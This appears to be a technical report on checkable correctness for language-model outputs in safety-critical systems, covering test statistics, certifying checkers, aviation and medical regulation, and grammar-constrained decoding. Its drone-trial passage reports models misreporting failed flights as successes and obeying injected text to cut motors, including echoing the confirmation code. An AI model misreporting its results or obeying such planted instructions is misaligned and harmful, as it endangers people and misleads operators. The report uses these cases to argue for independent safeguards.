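# Verifiable assertions and formal guarantees for language-model outputs in safety-critical systems

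## Why generated text needs checkable correctness in safety-critical systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Infusion pumps, flight controls, railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants are standard examples. Software has run such systems for decades. Engineers write down what the program must do, then gather evidence that it does it, and they gather more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

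A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Developers now build such models into larger systems, where the danger of a model's mistake depends mostly on where its output goes. The output may go to a parser, a program that breaks text into fields for other software to use. It may go to a machine, as in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), where language models flew drones by calling functions such as "take off" and a server relayed the commands to the autopilot. Or the output may go to a person, such as a pilot. Pilot assistance is among the first intended uses of Airbus's agreement with the French developer Mistral AI, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026).

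Human readers miss some errors in generated text. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but also gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which people overlooked. A model's own account of its work is also poor evidence. In the drone trials, the model told the operator that 62 of the 124 failed flights had succeeded. In 28 of those, the claim came from a server message, most often the word "success", which the server returned after the autopilot had accepted a movement command but before the aircraft had moved. In the other 34, the claim originated with the model.

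### Tokens, specifications and checkers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything it has produced so far. A simple routine then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities (this is sampling), appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole output y₁ y₂ … y_T for an input x is therefore a product:

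P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A language model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. Developers can switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, but that only makes the errors more repeatable. The probabilities measure how well a token continues the text, not whether a dose is right. Blocking invalid tokens during generation is useful because it can guarantee the form of the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is correct.

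In a hypothetical hospital case, a clinician's note reads "paracetamol 1 g by mouth every 6 hours, maximum 4 g in 24 hours". A language model must turn it into a record for the ordering system with four fields, `drug`, `dose_mg`, `interval_h` and `max_daily_mg`. The correct values are paracetamol, 1000, 6 and 4000. A missing zero in the dose would give the patient a tenth of the intended amount, while an extra zero would give 10 g at once, enough to cause severe liver damage.

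The specification is the precise statement of what an output must satisfy. Here it could be that all four values match the note after conversion of units. An assertion is a statement about an output that a program can evaluate as true or false, for instance that the doses in a day do not add up to more than the daily maximum:

dose_mg × 24 / interval_h ≤ max_daily_mg

For the right record, this is 1000 × 4 = 4000, which passes. A checker is a program that evaluates such assertions and accepts or rejects the output. It is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that satisfies it.

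A checker with only this one assertion can accept wrong records and reject correct ones. In the illustration, it would falsely accept a record with a dose of 500 mg when the note says 1 g, because the daily total of 2000 mg is below the 4000 mg limit. If the note instead read "1 g every 4 hours as needed, maximum 4 g in 24 hours", the order would be sensible, since the patient stops after four doses. But the checker would reject a faithful record of it, because it would calculate a daily total of 1000 × 6 = 6000 mg.

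For safety, soundness usually matters more than completeness, because a wrongly accepted order reaches the patient, while a wrongly rejected one is delayed and sent to a trusted fallback, such as a pharmacist. But a checker that rejects everything is sound but not useful. Soundness is also always relative to a specification, so if the specification omits the patient's weight, a sound checker can pass an order that harms a small child.

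### How far testing can go

An alternative is to run the component many times and count the failures. Reliability engineers have long had terms for this, which Zhao applies to language models. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands the system meets in use. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a response was a failure. For a program that always gives the same response to a given demand, the probability of dangerous failure on demand is the total probability of the demands whose responses the oracle marks as dangerous failures.

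Suppose that this probability is p and that n trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3%, and nothing stronger. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4.7 billion trials.

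Three billion runs of a language model may be feasible, since it can run in parallel on many machines, but judging the outputs is harder. At ten seconds per record, a pharmacist working without sleep would need about 950 years to check three billion drug records. An automatic oracle that could check them reliably would already be the checker we needed.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the task. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, sorts safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate no more than once a year, the level limits the average probability of dangerous failure per demand. For functions that operate more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from the standard. The test lengths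 are calculated with the rule of three and show how much testing is needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that a function is below the upper limit of each band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
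| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

The two scales measure different things, and confusing them can produce an error of a factor of a million. Suppose the hospital in the illustration processes 60 orders an hour, the whole function has to meet SIL 1, the lowest level, and nothing downstream catches a wrong record. Because the function is in use every minute, it belongs in the per-hour column, where SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. At 60 orders an hour, that means fewer than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per order, which takes some 18 million clean orders to support. Someone who used the per-demand column by mistake might think 30 were enough. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours, which is the lower edge of SIL 4 and the usual aviation limit for failures that would be catastrophic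 to an airliner, would take about 342,000 years of clean running on a single system.

For software, IEC 61508 relies on disciplined development and verification rather than black-box testing to reach such figures. Part 3 of the standard lists techniques that become stricter as the safety integrity level rises, on the grounds that a well-specified program built and reviewed carefully contains fewer dangerous faults. This approach mostly cannot be applied to a language model, because nobody wrote down its behaviour as requirements before training.

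The arithmetic also makes test evidence look stronger than it is. As Zhao sets out, it holds only if the demands are independent draws from one stable operational profile, the configuration stays fixed, the system resets between trials and the oracle is accurate. Language-model services tend to violate all of these conditions.

Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing only the format of prompts, while keeping their meaning, changed the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. If wording has a similar influence, repeated runs of one prompt add little new information. Running 100 notes 20 times each produces 2,000 outputs, and if none fail, the rule of three seems to put the failure rate below 0.15%. But if the wording of each note largely determines whether the model gets it right, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the bound is closer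 to 3%.

The mix of questions a model receives matters as much. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If we weight those scores by the mix of questions, a user who asks nine-tenths of the first kind would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59% from the same model.

Zhao also reports that Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A new model version, an edited system prompt or a different retrieval source changes the distribution that trials come from, so testers cannot simply add the old clean runs to the new ones. Strictly, the count starts again, though some of the old evidence may carry over if a separate argument supports it.

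Testing still works well for modest claims. Zhao's hypothetical acceptance rule for a customer-support service requires a serious-failure probability below 2.5% at 95% confidence, which takes only 119 independent conversations without a serious failure to show. Testing becomes difficult when the required probability is several orders of magnitude lower, as it is for most safety functions.

### Checking a result instead of trusting its producer

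An older solution relies on the fact that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Anyone who can check the answer can ignore how it was produced.

A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, which is extra data that makes the answer easy to verify. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed these algorithms in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). For example, given 1071 and 462, such a program can return their greatest common divisor, 21, with two multipliers, −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of 1071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side of this equation, and therefore 21, so no larger one exists. The user now knows that the answer is right for this input, even if the program that found it is full of bugs, and has to trust only this short proof and the checker's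 arithmetic.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the mid-1990s, applies the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may access only certain areas of memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver derives from the program the logical statement that has to hold, then uses a small proof checker to check the proof against it. If someone alters the program in transit, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. The receiver doesn't need to know how the supplier produced the proof, which may have taken days of work or come from an untrusted tool.

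This approach suits language models well because they are good at producing candidate answers, but those answers come with little reason to rely on them. If a sound checker checks every output, a component that errs once in a hundred outputs is as safe with respect to the specification as one that errs once in a million, though it triggers the fallback far more often. The safety argument also still holds when the model or prompt changes, because it depends on neither.

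The value of checking depends on the checker's soundness. If the component is wrong with probability p, and the checker accepts a wrong output with probability a, then wrong outputs get through at a rate of p × a. To get from one error in a hundred to one in a billion, a must be at most one in ten million. A second language model acting as judge would need testing on that scale, so the testing problem would remain. With a short deterministic program, engineers can instead read the code, analyse it and in good cases prove it correct.

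The checker must also be independent of the model it checks, as the drone trials show. When a model sent a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server returned an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code, and carried out the command if the model repeated it with the code. Ramos Silva and Burke planted text in the model's input instructing it to cut the motors. Models that followed the instruction also sent back the code, and the simulated aircraft's motors stopped. The confirmation added no protection because it came from the same source as the command. A geofence, a boundary that the server enforces by calculation, worked better. In 110 trials that tried to send an aircraft out of its zone, models declined 48 times, the server blocked the other 62 attempts, and no aircraft left the zone.

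Sixty-two blocked attempts alone are statistical evidence only that the fence's failure rate is below about 5%. A better reason to trust the fence is that it is fixed code that compares coordinates. Testing still found defects in that safety layer, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. Checkers are easier to get right than language models, but people still make mistakes when writing them.

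Drug orders have no witness as simple as the multipliers above. In the illustration, the component could return each value with the words it came from in the note, such as "1 g" for the dose. A checker can confirm that those words appear in the note and that 1 g equals 1000 mg. It is harder to confirm that they state the dose to give now rather than one the clinician has just stopped.

### What regulators require or propose

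Aviation authorities have long asked for evidence about software, and existing standards assume that its behaviour is specified, traceable to requirements and deterministically testable. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neural networks fit these standards badly. Test thoroughness is commonly measured by the share of a program's structure that the tests exercise. Every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100% while establishing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

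The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing new rules to fill the gap. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of draft rules for comment. EASA says the notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. For now, it does not cover generative language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the scope as supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), and says a future extension will cover generative AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* appears to class language models as hybrid AI, which waits for the same extension. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA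 had not yet published its responses on 10 September, and a second proposal, which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

EASA's concept paper on AI is non-binding guidance that prepares for later rules. The agency released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. EASA's announcement (2026) lists the additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention. The announcement does not mention language models, but the paper covers them. Ramos Silva and Burke report that the paper treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, whose design process the user cannot control, and allows it only up to development assurance level D. These levels run from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, and D is the lowest that carries any objectives.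 The model must also contribute to no hazard worse than a slight degradation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the opening chapters, also describes language models as in scope under strict limits on criticality.

The draft rules therefore exclude language models, and the draft guidance includes them only on terms that give them very little responsibility. For drones, Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the safety case for a system approved for real operations would have to leave the model out entirely and rely on a separate monitor and stop mechanism, both developed to an assured standard. Those in their prototype were not. Ramos Silva and Burke also note that no published aviation standard for assuring AI existed as of November 2026.

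For AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work, EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that those "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", meaning formal approval of the tool itself. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. Certifying algorithms rest on the same reasoning. EASA's draft rules also address changes between model versions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as ruling out learning during operation and allowing model updates only through controlled and documented changes. A hosted model that its provider alters without notice could hardly meet that requirement.

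The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has no comparable ceiling for language models in the most relevant laws, which apply according to what the software is for. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. Whether a person can check the recommendations therefore helps determine whether device regulation applies. In the illustration, a draft order shown next to the clinician's note might arguably qualify for this exclusion, while a component that sends the dose straight to an infusion pump would not.

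Software that does count as a device comes under the FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must verify that the design meets its stated requirements and validate that the product works for its intended use, which again requires a definition of correct output. In 2022, Congress gave manufacturers the option of a predetermined change control plan for later changes. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications and how it will test them, and once the FDA authorises the plan, changes within it need no new submission. The vendor of the drug-order component could use such a plan to move to a newer language model if the plan specified which tests the new version must pass.

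## How grammar-constrained generation guarantees a valid format

The easiest property to guarantee is format. With constrained decoding, a developer can make it impossible for a language model to leave out a closing bracket or write a word where a number belongs. A checker runs inside the generation loop and blocks every token that would break a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings are well formed. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered this in 2025 for JSON, a text format for records made up of named fields.

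### One decoding step

In the drug-order example, suppose the component has written `{"drug": "paracetamol", "dose_mg": ` and the grammar requires a whole number next. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would start the text "1 g", 0.30 to the digit `1`, 0.06 to the digit `5`, and 0.04 to other tokens that cannot begin a number. The checker sets every probability to zero except those of the two digits. These add up to 0.36, so the program divides each by 0.36, which gives 0.83 for `1` and 0.17 for `5`, and then samples as usual. The mask makes the model write a number where it would probably have written text, but it does not help choose the right dose, because `1` is still five times as likely as `5`.

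To put this in formulas, let L be the set of strings that the grammar permits, w the tokens produced so far, and text(w) the characters they spell. The sequence w is a viable prefix if some further tokens u can complete it:

viable(w) ⇔ there is a token sequence u such that text(w u) ∈ L

The masked distribution gives each candidate token v the probability

P_L(v | w) = P(v | w) · m(v) / Σ_v′ P(v′ | w) · m(v′), where m(v) = 1 if viable(w v) and 0 otherwise

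The rule is stricter for the end marker, a special token that stops generation, which gets m = 1 only if text(w) is already in L. In practice, engines usually act on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. They set a blocked token's score to minus infinity, as *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) describes, which makes its probability zero.

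The guarantee then follows by induction. The empty prefix is viable as long as the grammar permits at least one string. Every token that passes the mask leaves a viable prefix, so generation never reaches a dead end. The mask allows the end marker only after a complete valid string, so any output that finishes with the marker is in L, regardless of how good the model is.

The mask at each step depends only on whether a valid completion exists, not on how probable it is. Masking therefore doesn't reproduce the model's distribution over valid strings, and it can produce a valid string to which the model gave a very low probability.

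### Why tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

How hard it is to compute the mask depends on the grammar. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads one character at a time, can recognize any regular grammar. It can check a number, a date, a list of permitted drug names, or the whole four-field record in the illustration. It can't check parentheses nested to any depth, because it would have to count without limit. Context-free grammars can describe nesting because their rules can refer to themselves. Recognizing them requires a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile of symbols that changes only at the top. General JSON is context-free, since a list can contain lists, and so is the basic syntax of most programming languages.

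Practical tools usually read text in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, such as numbers, names and operators. It takes the longest match, so it reads "++" as one increment operator rather than two plus signs. A parser, usually a pushdown automaton, then checks whether the terminals come in a permitted order.

A language model's tokens don't always match the grammar's terminals. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, give three examples from JSON, where a token can be a whole terminal (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several at once (`}]`). The checker has to work out which terminals each token could become, for about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. Trying them one at a time is slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, timed a version of the Outlines library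 that did this on programming-language grammars, and it took 3 to 15 seconds per token.

Park and colleagues built a faster checker, GreatGramma. Bhat and colleagues explain it with a small grammar for sums:

E → A | A + E
A → N | ( E )

An expression E is a term A, alone or followed by a plus sign and another expression. A term is a number N or an expression in parentheses. The model's vocabulary contains `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`.

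After the model has written "1", the lexer is in the middle of a number, because another digit could still follow, and the parser's stack is empty. The token `+` would finish the number and start an operator. The parser can read a plus sign after a number, and "1+2" is one valid completion, so the checker allows `+`. To read a closing parenthesis after the number, the parser would have to remove a matching opening parenthesis from its stack. There is none, so the checker blocks `)`. After "(1", the stack holds an opening parenthesis, so the checker allows `)`.

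| Next token | What the parser would read | After "1" | After "(1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | a longer number | allowed | allowed |
| `+` | number, plus | allowed | allowed |
| `)` | number, closing parenthesis | blocked | allowed |
| `)+` | number, closing parenthesis, plus | blocked | allowed |
| `(` | number, opening parenthesis | blocked | blocked |
| end marker | number, end of text | allowed | blocked |

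GreatGramma does most of this computation before generation starts. It lists the short sequences of terminals that each token can produce from each lexer state, then sorts them by whether the parser accepts them always, never, or only with certain stacks. For example, the parser always accepts a number followed by a plus sign and never accepts a number followed by an opening parenthesis. Whether it accepts a number followed by a closing parenthesis depends on the stack, so GreatGramma tests only sequences of this kind during generation. On the programming-language grammars that had taken Outlines seconds, GreatGramma needed 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

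### A machine-checked proof, and the bug it exposed

Shortcuts like these are also where mistakes get in. Bhat and colleagues therefore rewrote GreatGramma's checker in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that mechanically verifies each step of a proof, and proved it correct. To their knowledge, this is the first machine-checked proof that covers a constrained-decoding algorithm from end to end. For every viable prefix w and every token v, the theorem states that

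the checker allows v ⇔ there is a token sequence u such that text(w v u) ∈ L

and that it allows the end marker exactly when text(w) ∈ L. Read from left to right, the first line is soundness: no allowed token leads to a dead end. Read from right to left, it is completeness: the checker never blocks a token that a valid output could use.

Completeness matters more for a decoding mask than for a checker that runs after generation. A record that the checker wrongly rejects goes to the fallback, but when a mask wrongly blocks a token, the model generates a different one and the result still looks valid. In the illustration, a mask that wrongly blocked the last zero of "1000" would leave a dose of 100 mg without warning.

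The theorem assumes that every character is also a token, that no terminal is empty, and that the lexer and parser are pruned, meaning that they can reach acceptance from every state. The most restrictive assumption is that there is a universal separator, a whitespace character that always ends the terminal before it and that the parser ignores.

GreatGramma needs the separator because infinitely many sequences of terminals can follow a lexer state, and the table has to be finite. If a separator can go between any two terminals, they never have to run together, so only the next terminal depends on the lexer's current state and any terminal can come after it. For JSON, Bhat and colleagues used the line break as the separator. A space would not work because JSON allows spaces inside quoted strings, but not raw line breaks.

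An attempt to prove that the lexer matched its specification revealed that the published version did not. Its designers had reused the lexer's start state to handle empty input, and allowed the end marker whenever the lexer was in that state. But some lexers return to their start state halfway through a terminal. For example, the pattern (ab)\*a matches any number of "ab" pairs followed by a final "a". After reading "ab", the lexer is back in its start state, so the old checker let the output end there, even though the final "a" was missing. The fix was to add a separate start state to which the lexer never returns by reading characters.

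The proof takes the lexer and parser as given rather than deriving them from a grammar file, so someone has to prove its assumptions anew for each grammar. Bhat and colleagues did this for a simple form of JSON. Their Lean program also contains a search that can take exponential time, because they wrote it to make the proof clear rather than to run fast. A product that uses one of the popular engines runs different code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

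### How the main engines compare

Other engines have had worse faults than the one in GreatGramma. When Park and colleagues tested the widely used engine XGrammar in early 2025, it failed to compile their Java grammar, and on Python and Go it crashed or went into an endless loop. SynCode blocked valid tokens in Go.

Newer versions do better. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five engines, including its own, PSC, on existing programs and JSON data. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 vocabulary. Mask time is the average time to compute the list of allowed tokens for one step.

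| Engine | Valid SQL queries accepted | Mask time, SQL | JSON samples judged correctly | Mask time, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 99.7% | 325 ms | 100.0% | 26 ms |
| Formatron | 67.0% | 304 ms | stopped responding | – |
| GreatGramma | 97.1% | 21 ms | 99.6% | 8.6 ms |
| LLGuidance | 99.9% | 0.83 ms | 99.9% | 0.07 ms |
| PSC | 99.9% | 0.003 ms | 99.6% | 0.002 ms |

The SQL column tests only completeness, because all the SQL samples were valid and a checker that allowed everything would have scored 100%. The JSON samples included invalid ones, so they also test soundness. Formatron scored low because it rejected column aliases, a routine feature of SQL. LLGuidance rejected the Go grammar as too complex. PSC's remaining errors all came from the lexer it reuses from GreatGramma. One cause was that some vocabularies split a single Unicode character across several tokens, which the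 lexer cannot handle.

The engines get their speed in different ways. Outlines began with regular expressions, for which it can compute the allowed tokens for every automaton state in advance. For context-free grammars, current versions of Outlines use LLGuidance by default and have no engine of their own, according to *GRID* (2026). XGrammar sorts tokens in advance into accepted, rejected and context-dependent ones, much as GreatGramma does. This suits a fixed grammar better than one that arrives with each request, a case that *XGrammar-2* (2026) addresses. LLGuidance prepares almost nothing in advance and parses quickly during generation. PSC uses the mathematical result that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognize the stacks on which the parser would accept that token. Li and colleagues merge these automata into one, which reads the stack once and returns the entire mask. Preparation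 takes about half a minute for an average JSON schema, but 78 minutes and 255 GiB of memory for SQL.

The engines' speed ranking changes with the grammar. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) timed engines on the much simpler task of choosing one name from a list of up to 10,000 tools. XGrammar took 5 to 10 microseconds per step, compared with 73 to 141 for LLGuidance. However, XGrammar needed up to a quarter of a second to compile the list, while LLGuidance needed at most 24 milliseconds.

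On a current server, constraining output to JSON now slows generation only modestly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that a JSON constraint would at least halve the number of tokens per second. On version 0.23 of vLLM, a common program for serving models, it slowed generation by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, because the server computes the mask while the model is computing its probabilities. With eight requests in parallel, one tested model went from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second, and the other from 1,121 to 1,063. Without the constraint, the first model took about 7 milliseconds per step, which is ample time to compute a mask that takes a fraction of a millisecond but not one that takes 300 milliseconds.

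### Where the guarantee stops

Every service limits how many tokens a model may produce. If generation hits the limit, the result can be a viable prefix that isn't valid JSON, such as `{"drug": "paracetamol", "dose_mg": 10`, even though each token was allowed. The theorem does not exclude this, and it does not guarantee that generation will ever stop, since a model can keep adding permitted spaces.

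Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, measured how bad this gets when space is tight. They gave two small models 100 tasks that called for a JSON record, and capped each output at 1.1 times the length of the reference answer. With Outlines, SynCode or XGrammar, at most 36 of the 100 outputs were valid JSON, mainly because the models spent tokens on spaces and line breaks. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped little. Their own method, TruncProof, adds the limit to the definition of a viable prefix:

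there is a token sequence u such that text(w v u) ∈ L and w v u has at most N tokens

The method estimates in advance the minimum number of tokens each part of the grammar needs, and blocks any token that would leave too little room to finish the output within the token limit. With this method, all 100 outputs were valid.

This is not clearly safer. When Gemma 2 2B always took the most probable allowed token, TruncProof produced 21 records that matched the reference answer, and Outlines produced 22. Outlines also produced 64 broken records, which any parser would reject, and 14 that were valid but wrong. TruncProof's other 79 records were all valid but wrong. A check of the required fields and types would catch 38 of those but miss 41, compared with 11 missed for Outlines. Searching over many possible continuations raised TruncProof's matches to 58 but took 20 times as long. For a drug order,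 it seems better to set a generous limit and send any output that reaches it to the fallback.

Some languages don't fit the usual division between lexer and parser. Whitespace carries meaning in Python and in YAML, a format for configuration files, so these languages may have no character that the parser can ignore everywhere, and the GreatGramma theorem may not apply. Java has a similar but smaller problem. In `List<List<T>>`, a lexer that takes the longest match reads the final `>>` as a bit-shift operator instead of two separate brackets. Park and colleagues left this feature out of the Java grammar they used in their tests.

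*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) handles such cases with an engine for the grammars of Tree-sitter, a parsing tool that code editors use. The engine tracks several possible parses of the unfinished text, checks each candidate token against them, and allows the token if at least one parse remains valid. Bouayad argues that the engine is sound and complete for the full Tree-sitter specification, including Python's indentation, if the grammar is well formed.

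The grammar can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect checker enforces the wrong rules. Li and colleagues found that an SQL grammar from earlier research had no rule for the NOT operator in conditions. Suppose a hospital component with that grammar has to list the patients who are not allergic to penicillin. The model cannot write the most natural query. It might find an equivalent one, or it might produce a valid query that lists the allergic patients. Copying a grammar from one engine's format to another introduces errors too. *GRID* replayed 11 recorded SQL outputs through several engines, each with its own version of what was meant to be the same grammar, and every engine except GRID's own rejected at least one output.

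Many languages have no published grammar. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, counted at least 59 specialized languages in the programming interfaces of Amazon's cloud services, and had a language model write grammars from records of accepted and rejected queries. For two of the three query languages they tried, the grammars rejected almost no valid queries but accepted nearly half of the invalid ones. An older automatic method produced a grammar that rejected nearly every valid query. Constrained decoding with the better grammars would prevent many failed calls, but the service would still reject some queries that the grammar accepts.

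### Models that do not write from left to right

The methods so far assume that text is generated from left to right, but diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each step, in any order, until none are left. There is no prefix to test, and masking invalid tokens at each position separately does not guarantee valid output. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a model that fills both positions at once can produce "..", which is not a valid number.

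Mündler and colleagues replace the viable prefix with a text that has holes in it. After each proposed change, their checker tests whether the holes can be filled to give a valid string. It accepts the C++ fragment `int □ () { □ 2; }`, where □ marks a hole, because `int main() {return 2;}` is a valid completion. The possible completions of such a fragment, valid or not, form a regular language, which a finite automaton can recognize. The checker combines that automaton with the context-free grammar and searches for a string that satisfies both. If there is none, it rejects the change and the model proposes another.

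After 100 rejections on one output, the method stops using the model and fills the holes with a string found by the search. This step produces much of the success rate. On a task of extracting JSON records from text, the diffusion model Dream 7B wrote valid output 22.7% of the time without constraints, 45.4% with rejection alone and 100% with forced completion. The share of correct records rose only from 7.4% to 14.4%. The forced text only has to satisfy the grammar, so it could put any number in an empty `dose_mg` field. A safety-critical system should therefore treat an output that needed forced completion as a failure, even though its format is valid.

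Zhang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, also propose tokens and then test them, but use the model's own predictions for the remaining blanks to judge whether a token can work. Dang and Ermon object that methods of this type can exhaust any fixed number of attempts, because acceptable proposals may be very rare. They draw all the positions together instead, from

P(y₁ … y_n | valid) ∝ P₁(y₁) · P₂(y₂) · … · P_n(y_n) if y₁ … y_n ∈ L, and 0 otherwise

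Here P_i is the model's prediction for position i. If it gives "1" and "." a probability of one half each in both positions, the four possible strings are equally likely at first. Removing ".." leaves "11", "1." and ".1" with a probability of one third each. Longer texts have too many possible strings to list, so the algorithm works backwards through a finite automaton. For each position and state, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a valid end, then uses those sums to choose tokens that are guaranteed to form a valid string.

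On a test of function calls, this raised Dream 7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model took its most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. It added less than 5% to the running time. The method works only for finite automata, so it cannot enforce nesting of unlimited depth, but a record with four fixed fields, like the drug order in the illustration, needs no nesting.

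## Why correctly formatted output can still be wrong

In the drug-order illustration, the schema requires a whole number in `interval_h`. The correct value is 6, but a record with 4 also passes every format check. The patient would then get 6 g of paracetamol a day instead of the 4 g allowed in the note. This is a semantic error, meaning that the content is wrong even though the format is correct. The schema can't rule out 4, because it would be the right value for another patient. Catching the error requires a rule about doses, such as the daily maximum, which the next section covers.

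Some semantic errors would occur in any format, because the model misinterpreted its input. Others are caused by the format constraint, which can lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one.

### How often valid records contain wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the models' output with a reference answer. The texts came from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The scans and recordings were converted to written text first, so the scores do not depend on how well the models read images or recognize speech.

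On the Wikipedia passages, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's records satisfied the schema, but only 82.5% of the values were correct, and only 48.6% of the records had every value correct. The highest share of correct values from any model was 83.0% on these passages, 67.2% on scanned documents, and 23.7% on the long meeting transcripts.

Strict scoring explains part of the gap. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American", and so does a correct list if its order differs from the reference. But other errors would matter in any application. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded the range as 25 to 35.

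Like drug orders, some restaurant orders are unsafe to accept. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on 300 orders from a small menu. For each order, the model had to list the items and either accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. With the schema enforced, every output was correctly formatted, but GPT-OSS 120B got 81.3% of the orders exactly right, Llama 3.1 8B 36.0%, Qwen3 30B 30.7% and Gemma 2 2B 2.0%. In 41.7% of all cases, Gemma accepted an order it should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy.

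GPT-OSS made no unsafe acceptances with the schema enforced. But only about half of the 300 orders could have led to one, so by the rule of three, the true rate for such orders could still be as high as about 2%.

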